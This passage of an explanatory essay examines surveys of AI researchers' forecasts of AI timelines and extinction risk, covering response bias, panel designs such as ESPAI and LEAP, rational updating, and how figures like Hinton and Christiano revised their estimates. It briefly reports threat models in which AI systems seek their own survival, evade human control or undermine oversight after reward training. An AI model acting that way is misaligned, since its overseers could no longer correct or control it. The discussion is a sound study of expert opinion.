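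In 2023 AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates, with some exceptions. Women were 66% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up about a tenth of the population, so they would have been nearly 7% of respondents. If women's average estimate of some risk were ten points lower than men's, weighting women by their share of the population would lower the overall average by only about a third of a point.

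People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply as everyone else. Those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more alarming. If they made up 40% of the authors, the correction would make the HLMI date less than a year earlier.

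Senior researchers also replied less often. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part. Of those who did, 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all participants, so their lower response rate can hardly have affected this result.

AI safety researchers are probably over-represented among respondents, but there are few of them. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and most people who work on AI safety would presumably have chosen that answer. Even if everyone in that 10.3% had given extinction at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 46.5% to about 40%.

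Together these checks make a very large bias unlikely. They can't rule out a moderate one, because AI Impacts could look up non-respondents' citations or education but not their opinions. Two professors with identical careers may differ in how seriously they take AI risk, and one may delete the invitation for that reason. Looking separately at people who had hardly thought about the subject doesn't fully solve this problem, since they too chose to reply. In 2024 the organizers asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 gave any, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down.

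Grace and colleagues also defend the response rate as normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This shows that AI Impacts didn't recruit unusually badly, but a typical response rate can still produce a biased result. A better test would be to take a small random sample of the people invited, try much harder to get answers from them, and see whether their views differ from those of the other respondents. Grace suggests a similar test in which some people would receive far more than $50.

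Even if every researcher responded, one kind of selection would remain. People who expect little from a technology are less likely to make a career of it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may therefore over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. This could bias predictions of what AI will do, but not estimates of what AI researchers think, since they are the people the surveys are meant to describe.

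### When the membership changes

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the effect of changing membership on an average (the composition effect) from changes within groups. Suppose the field consists of several groups, each with a share *s* of the members and an average answer *m*. The overall average is the sum of *s* × *m* over the groups, and the change between two rounds splits exactly into two parts:

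*change in overall average = Σ (change in s × midpoint of m) + Σ (change in m × midpoint of s)*

The first sum is the effect of changing membership, and the second is the effect of changing answers within the groups. "Midpoint" means the average of the values in the two rounds.

In a hypothetical example, one group puts the risk at 10% and another at 30%, and neither changes its view. If the second group grows from 20% to 40% of the field, the overall average rises from 14% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) to 18% (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30). The change in the field's membership accounts for the whole 4-point increase.

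If the first group's average had also risen from 10% to 12%, the overall average would have risen to 19.2%. Changes in membership would then account for −0.2 × 11 + 0.2 × 30 = 3.8 points of the increase, and changed answers for 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. The formula doesn't work for medians, because the median of the whole field can't be calculated from the medians of its groups.

The mean answer to ESPAI's general extinction question rose from 16.2% to 18.3% in little more than a year. For a change in who responded to explain the whole rise, a group whose average answer was 20 points higher than everyone else's would have had to increase its share of the sample by more than 10 percentage points. If the group's average was only 10 points higher, its share would have had to increase by about 20 points.

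The field has expanded quickly and newcomers seem more worried than experienced researchers, but the difference is too small for an influx of newcomers to change survey results much. In 2023, AI Impacts found that 54.4% of respondents with at least five years in their current field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51.4% of those with at least ten years and 48.0% of those with at least twenty. If about half of all respondents had less than five years' experience, the share among these newcomers would have been about 61%, seven points higher than among the rest. Increasing the proportion of newcomers from 50% to 60% would then raise the overall share by only about 0.7 points.

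### How far apart the groups are

The gap between AI researchers in general and people who work on preventing catastrophes is much larger. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Three quarters gave at least 14%, and nobody gave less than 5%. By contrast, a quarter of ESPAI respondents in December 2024 gave 1% or less.

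The summit's question covered extinction from any cause by 2100, whereas ESPAI's general question covers only AI and has no deadline. Some attendees also said they would count permanent disempowerment only if human values were lost as well. These differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. People who think the risk is negligible rarely devote their careers to it or attend a summit about it, and the 59 include only attendees who agreed to have their answers published.

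The same people gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. ESPAI's question about full automation of labor is worded similarly, and its 2024 forecast was 2098. Automating 90% of jobs is easier than automating all of them, and the summit figure is a median of individual dates, but most of the 65-year gap probably comes from differences in who was surveyed.

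The estimates rise from 5% in October 2023 to 10% in December 2024 and 25% in February 2026, but the last increase is not evidence of a trend, because the 25% comes from safety specialists and the earlier figures come from AI researchers. A group this small can't distort a large survey much, though. Adding all 59 specialists' answers to the 1,489 from the 2024 ESPAI would raise that survey's mean from 18.2% to 18.8%.

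Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included several kinds of expert and asked how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. A third were similarly unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. (The paper's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit its detailed results.)

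The groups differed widely on whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. They were closer on whether technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, with averages of 4.71, 3.95 and 3.71. Many people outside AI safety apparently think the danger is exaggerated but still worth attention.

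Field's figures for safety researchers are very uncertain. All nine published averages for this group are whole multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship program. The survey is better evidence about the academics, who made up two thirds of the sample. It suggests that most people who answer surveys like ESPAI have never studied the arguments about AI risk in any depth. But the most worried participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so neither side was clearly better informed.

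Applying Kitagawa's method to safety researchers and everyone else could mislead, because people often go into safety research after becoming worried about AI. Suppose a researcher raises her estimate from 10% to 30% and moves into AI safety, where 30% is typical. Neither group's average changes much, so the formula attributes the rise in the overall average to membership, even though it came entirely from one person changing her mind. The method is safer with characteristics that opinions can't affect, such as the year someone started a PhD. To detect people moving into or out of AI safety, a survey would have to question the same people again.

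## Whether the same people changed their minds

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) draws a new sample for each round, so it can show how opinion in the field has moved but not which researchers changed their minds. If 40% of researchers are worried about extinction in two consecutive rounds, it may be that nobody changed their mind, or that half of the worried researchers stopped worrying while an equal number of others started. Researchers could distinguish these cases with a panel, which surveys the same people in each round.

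A panel also measures average change more precisely, because lasting differences between people cancel out. If answers have a standard deviation of *σ* in both rounds and people's two answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the average change among *n* people is

*σ √(2(1 − ρ) / n)*

For two separate samples, the correlation *ρ* is zero. The standard deviation on ESPAI's general extinction question in 2022 was 22 percentage points. With that spread, two separate samples of 100 people give a standard error of 3.1 points for the change in the mean. If the same 100 people answer twice with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 1.4 points. Separate samples would have to be five times as large to match that. Some surveys outside AI have switched designs. The Richmond Fed's *The CFO Survey Methods* explains that a survey of American finance chiefs switched from repeated cross-sections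 to a panel after a review of its methods.

The main weakness of panels is drop-out. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan review of the problem, distinguishes people who can't be found from those who are found but don't reply, perhaps because they are busy, tired of the panel or no longer interested. Lost interest is the most worrying cause in a survey about AI, because the people who lose interest may tend to hold particular opinions.

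Suppose a panel starts with 50 people who put the risk at 5% and 50 who put it at 15%, so the average is 10%. If half of the more worried people leave and nobody changes their mind, the average falls to 8.3%. An analyst can avoid mistaking this for a change of opinion by comparing only people who answered both times. But the people who stayed may have changed their minds more, or less, than those who left, and the analyst can't check because the leavers' later opinions are missing.

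### Forty-nine researchers in 2016 and 2019

In autumn 2019, for *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the first ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with their own forecasts from 2016. The definition of HLMI and the answer format were the same both times.

The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Although three years had passed, its expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. The 10% date shifted later by only five years, but the 90% date shifted by 29.

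Zhang and colleagues combined answers by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define the individual curves, whereas AI Impacts averages the curves themselves. Their method gave a 50% date of 2058 for the full 2016 sample and 2060 for a new sample of 289 researchers in 2019. So the people who answered twice seem to have become more skeptical while the field's overall forecast barely changed. However, the new sample was forecasting a somewhat easier achievement, which should have made its date earlier.

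The 49 people who replied again were slightly unusual. In 2016, their forecast date for HLMI was four years later than the full sample's. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tended to expect HLMI sooner, made up 14% of those who replied again and 29% of those who didn't. Drop-out can't explain the move to 2076, because both dates come from the same 49 people, but it makes their answers a poorer guide to everyone else's views.

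To test whether the shift could be due to chance, the researchers measured the distance between the 2016 and 2019 curves using the Wasserstein metric, which is essentially the area between them, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the widest vertical gap. That gap was 18.7 percentage points, at around 2075, where the 2016 curve is at 67.5% and the 2019 curve is at 48.8%. They then ran a randomization test, shuffling the labels "2016" and "2019" and counting how often the shuffled curves were at least as far apart as the real ones. This happened about 10% of the time for the area and 11% for the gap, so neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

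The researchers also tested the two answer formats separately. They found p = 0.03 for the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years, and p = 0.86 for the 27 who named years for fixed probabilities. The median answers suggest why:

| Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 22% | 10% |
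| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |

This test, a version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the changes by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. People who gave probabilities became more skeptical at every horizon. Among those who named years, two of the waits got a little longer and one got shorter, so there was no consistent movement.

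The evidence that the answer format determines whether people appear to change their minds is weak. Both groups leaned towards longer waits, one by 2.23 standard errors and the other by 0.18, and chance would produce a difference that large between the groups about one time in seven. The result of p = 0.03 is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested both formats, and the simplest correction for running two tests doubles the p-value to just over 0.05.

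Even a panel this small can rule out some changes. If a shift of 14 years has a p-value of about 0.10, its standard error must be roughly eight or nine years, so the data would fit anything from a date three years earlier to one about 30 years later. This is only a rough guide, because the randomization test compared whole curves. Still, researchers from the 2016 survey probably hadn't moved their date earlier by anything like 13 years, which is how far the ESPAI date moved between 2022 and 2023. But the panel is too small to show whether their views stayed the same or turned sharply towards skepticism, and it ended before GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

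The evidence is clearer on the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Sixty-eight people answered a question about five long-run outcomes in both surveys, and the researchers scored their answers from −2 for "extremely bad" to 2 for "extremely good". The average was 0.48 in 2016 and changed by less than 0.01, with a standard error of 0.09. That rules out an average change of more than about 0.2 in either direction, although people could have become more afraid of the worst outcome without changing the average if they also became more hopeful about the others.

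### Four months of argument

Researchers can also use a panel to see whether arguments change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in teams and could revise their forecasts as they went. Superforecasters and experts were in separate teams at first and in mixed teams later.

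Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

One explanation is that many participants didn't engage deeply enough. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so skeptics may not have heard the best arguments for concern. Shallow engagement probably contributed, but it doesn't explain why the most active participants hardly changed their minds either.

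Another explanation is that people chose their side for reasons that debate rarely addresses. People who become experts on catastrophic risk have usually found the arguments convincing already, while superforecasters earned their reputation partly by assuming that dramatic change is rare. The two groups can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much weight to give a detailed catastrophe scenario against the long record of human survival.

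Participants also had no results to learn from, since nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100. Neither group had a better record that might have persuaded the other to defer to it. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to use questions about 2030 to check whether the best medium-term forecasters hold different views on long-term risk. The results would give both groups a better reason to change their views than another round of debate.

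The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it mostly tested whether arguments change people's minds without dramatic news. The participants may already have known the main arguments, in which case hearing them again should have changed little, even if they were open to persuasion.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute started in June 2025, follows people as AI changes. About 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public receive a new set of questions roughly every month and explain their answers. The experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

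*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the panel's organizers sought out prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. LEAP can therefore show whether influential people are changing their minds, but its averages don't belong in the ESPAI series because ESPAI covers a much broader group of researchers.

Most of LEAP's questions have been new, so the panel has produced much less evidence about change than its design allows. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question from an earlier wave in April and May 2026. The title of its report on that wave refers to updated timelines, but the repeated question was about AI's overall impact by 2040.

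The question uses a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists give a probability for each level, and the institute calculates the level they expect on average.

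| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered in both waves. An increase of 0.20 is modest, equivalent to a person moving 10 percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 9. But the share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from Level 7 to Level 8.

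These averages combine increases and decreases. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. If these shares refer to the 264, about 40 people raised their forecasts by that much and 29 lowered them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The average increases are harder to dismiss. If individual changes follow a bell curve and 26% of them are larger than one level, the standard deviation of the changes is about 0.9. With at most 60 superforecasters, at least 204 of the 264 must be experts, so the standard error is about 0.06 for the experts and 0.12 for the superforecasters. On these estimates, both increases are a little over three standard errors.

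The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Months of organized argument in the persuasion tournament had brought the two groups hardly any closer on extinction. One plausible reason for the difference is that LEAP's panelists had new developments in AI to react to, while the tournament's participants mostly had one another's arguments. The questions were also very different, and it is easier to agree that AI will matter as much as electricity than on the chance that it causes human extinction.

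### Changed minds or changed members

LEAP's membership can affect its results too, because some panelists skip waves or leave. Let *S₁* and *S₂* be the average answers of those who took part both times. Let *L* be the earlier average of the leavers, who made up a share *l* of the earlier respondents, and *J* the later average of the joiners, who make up a share *j* of the later ones. Then

*change in overall average = (S₂ − S₁) + j(J − S₂) − l(L − S₁)*

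Only *S₂ − S₁* measures whether people changed their minds. If a fifth of the original experts had left, and they had averaged 7.5 while the others averaged 7.86, their departure alone would have raised the panel's average by 0.07, about a third of the 0.20 increase the institute found. The institute's figure covers only people who answered twice, so this kind of error can't have affected it.

The mix of experts also seems to vary little between waves. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts replied, about 82% of the full group, and the rate ranged from 75% among industry experts to 88% among economists. When the institute compared the four kinds of expert on many questions from the first three waves, it found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of 408 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%. If the groups answer this similarly, a few more economists in one wave would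 barely change the average.

A bigger concern is that the 264 people who stayed may differ from those who didn't. They make up about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters on the panel. If the others hadn't changed their views at all, the average increase among experts would be about 0.13 instead of 0.20. Answering monthly questions about AI probably also leads people to follow the news more closely, so the panel may make its members less typical over time.

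### What LEAP can't yet show about timelines and risks

The spring wave also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. There are no earlier answers to the same question, so these figures can't show whether anyone's timeline changed.

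The experts' dates provide a baseline for later waves, as long as analysts remember that they are conditional. Someone who gave the condition an 80% chance of holding, and agreement by 2050 a 50% chance if it held, would give only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 if the condition held, so this person's overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. Comparing the conditional 2050 with an unconditional date from another survey would therefore make the panel look seven years more optimistic about progress than it is.

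Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates of danger from May and June 2026, but doesn't report whether they had changed since an earlier wave. The institute asked how likely it is that, by 2100, a catastrophe involving AI will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

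These conditional answers could help explain a later shift in concern. Suppose one expert holds both of those views and considers only slow and rapid progress possible. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, her overall risk estimate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, even though she thinks each speed is as dangerous as before. If a later wave repeats the questions, the institute could separate such changes from changes of mind about how dangerous rapid progress would be. ESPAI can't separate them because it has no questions about risk under different speeds of progress.

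In June and July 2026 the panel turned to health, economic growth and life satisfaction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports no repeated questions either. The answers about AI's impact by 2040 are therefore still the best evidence from LEAP on whether individual experts changed their minds. They support the claim that experts now expect AI to matter more than they expected in 2025, but they don't show whether experts have become more afraid of it.

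### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how views changed over little more than an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who wrote the study with Soares, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

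Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher band, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same band. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, so a modest change in the answers again moved the median a long way.

The people who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among those with a little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate, and the average increase was 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, estimates changed by three points on average. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, though two people are too few to show a trend. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the least informed weren't simply catching up with the rest.

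The study shows that a single event can shift what people write on a form that same evening. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Even in such a short study, 40 of the 129 people who completed the earlier form didn't complete the later one. If some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the average for the remaining 89 overstates the talk's effect.

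### Why beliefs shouldn't drift predictably

Many people in that audience could have guessed that a talk about extinction would leave them more worried. If they also expected to have good reasons for it, they should have given the higher number before the talk began. In general, rational forecasters can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction, because they would already have made the revision. If *p₀* is the probability now and *p₁* the probability after some news arrives, then

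*p₀ = E(p₁)*

where *E* means the average over all the news the forecaster thinks possible. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that HLMI will exist by 2040. She sees a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough this year that would raise her to 50%, and otherwise she would fall to 10%. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. She knows that she will change her mind, but she can't say in advance which way she should lean.

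This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a 50% date, which can reasonably move a year later for each year that passes without a breakthrough. The rule also allows a whole field to move in the same direction. Thousands of researchers saw ChatGPT within a few months, so their shared shift is much more like one surprise than thousands of independent ones. The increase in LEAP could likewise be a sensible reaction by 264 people to the same nine months of news.

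In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when someone is sure. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. For a rational forecaster, the two must balance on average:

*E[Σ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]*

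Here *p_T* is the last probability in the series. For a single piece of news, both sides equal E(*p₁*²) − *p₀*², because the average of *p₁* is *p₀*. The researcher in the example moves by 0.3 with probability 0.25 and by 0.1 otherwise, so her expected movement is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03. Her uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and becomes 0.25 after a breakthrough or 0.09 without one. The average of these is 0.13, so the expected reduction is also 0.03.

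Suppose she instead swings from 20% to 50% and back twice. Her movement is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, but she ends as uncertain as she began. If people do this on many questions, they are overreacting to news, or their answers contain a lot of noise. With slow drift, movement is smaller than the drop in uncertainty. Someone who climbs from 50% to 100% in ten equal steps has a movement of only 0.025 but loses 0.25 of uncertainty, which suggests that they could have moved sooner. A single series isn't enough to establish either problem, because an unlucky run of news can produce either pattern.

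The test requires the same person's probabilities for the same event, which medians from different samples don't provide. Samples differ by chance, so the median can move even if nobody has learned anything. Even in a fixed group of rational people, the median can drift predictably. Suppose three people each give a 10% chance, and each will independently get evidence that has a 20% chance of raising their probability to 50% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0%. Each person's expected probability stays at 10%. But the median will rise to 50% only if at least two of them raise their probabilities, which has a 10.4% chance, and it will otherwise fall to 0%, so the expected median is 5.2%.

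The test therefore can't be applied to ESPAI's medians, but it might work on LEAP's individual answers. The institute could take each panelist's probability that AI will reach at least Level 8 by 2040 and compare the movement between waves with the reduction in uncertainty. It wouldn't have to wait until 2040, because the equality holds over any period. But everyone saw the same news, so two waves about one outcome would provide little evidence, and the institute would need to repeat many different questions. About half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from each panelist's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between panelists, so the panelists have plenty left to learn.

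## What a researcher's old statements say about present beliefs

Surveys keep their respondents anonymous, so people who want to know what a particular researcher thinks usually rely on her public statements, many of which are years old. They might infer, for example, that a researcher who called the risk negligible in 2016 still thinks so. That inference holds only if she meant what she said, the person repeating it kept the context, she was answering the question that interests us now, and she has not changed her mind since.

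Statements often lose their context within days. In spring 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, appeared on the podcast Bankless. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* and TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, whose headline gave 50%, both covered that interview. Christiano had given a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. He had also given roughly even odds of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Judging by what he wrote soon afterwards, "doom" included bad futures that people survive. Someone who found the two headlines a year apart could easily think he had changed his mind.

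Statements from 2026 have also been misreported. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", or by 2036. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed this to "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) attributed Hubinger's figure to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned.

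In November Christiano told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Antena 3's Romanian report *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* opens by saying that he expects many people to die this way in the near future. But the most likely cause of death can have a probability well below 50%. Heart disease, the leading cause in the United States, accounts for only about a fifth of deaths.

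### Hinton's dates and Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known researcher to have changed his mind. In 2015 the New Yorker reported that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Asked whether people could control such a system, he answered that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and gave a baby and its mother as the exception.

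Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He also said he hadn't wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly while he still had his job. His change of timeline and his new willingness to speak became public together, so a reader who knew only the headlines couldn't have told one from the other.

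Hinton's risk estimate has moved less than the coverage suggests. Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024), an Indonesian report, describes a December 2024 BBC radio interview about the chance of extinction within three decades. Asked whether anything had changed since his earlier estimate, Hinton replied, "not really, 10% to 20%." Okezone presented this as an increase because the earlier figure had been 10%. Hinton gave the same reason as in 2015, including the example of the mother and baby.

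By September 2026 the period in question had shrunk to a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about the claim that the risk was above 10%, and that he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to estimate it. According to 凤凰网, he said in the same interview that he had once thought of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now thought of perhaps 10 or even less.

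If the yearly risk is constant, 10–20% over thirty years implies 3.5–7% over ten, so 10% in a decade is somewhat higher than Hinton's 2024 estimate. Expecting superhuman AI sooner could by itself explain the difference. The interviewer also suggested the 10% figure, and Hinton might have agreed just as readily that 7% or 15% was not unreasonable.

An old statement can be out of date in one part and current in another. By 2023 Hinton's view of the date was very different from the one he gave in 2015, but in December 2024 he still held his 2015 argument about control.

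### Bengio moved and LeCun didn't

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton. All three saw the same systems appear but reacted very differently.

Bengio's timeline for AI shortened as much as Hinton's. In a TED talk quoted by International Business Times, he said researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries" but that it might now take only a few years. In 2023 he signed both an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In an essay that August, he wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years without taking them seriously enough. He thought this was partly because dangerous systems had seemed distant, and partly because it is hard to accept that one's life's work could do great harm.

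His concern about the risk therefore grew as his predicted date moved earlier, and he didn't present himself as someone who had been hiding his fears. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon" and that deploying them would be unacceptable. These statements clearly show that his concern grew, but not by how much, because they don't include a series of probabilities.

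LeCun has been far more consistent. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that evolution gave humans their drive to dominate, and that an intelligent machine wouldn't have that drive unless somebody built it in. In June 2023, a month after Hinton left Google, LeCun told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was ridiculous.

The evidence of LeCun's view in 2026 is weaker. International Business Times names him among critics who dismiss the percentages as gut feelings, but it calls him "Meta's Yann LeCun". He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own company, so the description of his opinion may be out of date too. The objection also doesn't distinguish him from Hinton, who told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Hinton concludes that we should be cautious, while LeCun concludes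 that we shouldn't take the numbers seriously. LeCun probably still holds his earlier view, because he has repeated it for many years and through large changes in AI.

### Christiano's numbers

Christiano has published more detailed estimates than the other three, so his record is the most useful and the easiest to misread. Soon after the Bankless interview, he listed his probabilities, largely to clear up confusion over figures he had given on podcasts. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for systems that people build and 7 for later systems that those machines build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period.

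He also warned readers not to take the numbers too literally. He might answer 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another, usually without having learned anything new. A change from 22% to 30% in a later interview would therefore be very weak evidence that his beliefs had changed.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The 15% covers only the period to September 2029, whereas the 22% from 2023 had no deadline, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean his estimate fell.

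His 2023 timeline allows a fairer comparison. Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, summarizes it as a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If such AI carried a 22% risk of takeover whenever it arrived, the risk by 2030 was

*0.15 × 0.22 ≈ 3%*

His estimate for roughly the same period is now 15%, about five times as high as before. He could reach that figure without thinking powerful AI is any more dangerous than he did then. If he still put the danger at 22%, a 68% chance of such AI within three years would give 15%.

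Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk from a careless approach to AI has stayed about the same since 2023, though he now expects much faster progress. In 2023 he put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a set of lectures from November, he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip". The two conditions are similar but not identical. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes him giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and admitting that his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress.

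Besides speed, he also cited the continued difficulty of alignment in his September statement. Companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and he had long thought this might lead the agents to undermine human control. Recent incidents suggested to him that the problem was no longer just theoretical. So he has probably become somewhat more worried about the systems themselves, but we can't tell from his numbers how much more.

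The November interview could also be misread as showing a big increase in Christiano's estimate. He said that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", but he could have said this while still holding the 4% estimate he had given two months earlier. 4% is four times as large as 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times as large as 4%.

Between 2023 and 2026, readers had little sign that the old list was going out of date. Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, remarks that Christiano had published little in recent years. Christiano spent two of those years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. A researcher may be silent because nothing has changed, or because their job makes speaking awkward.

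### The statements of September 2026

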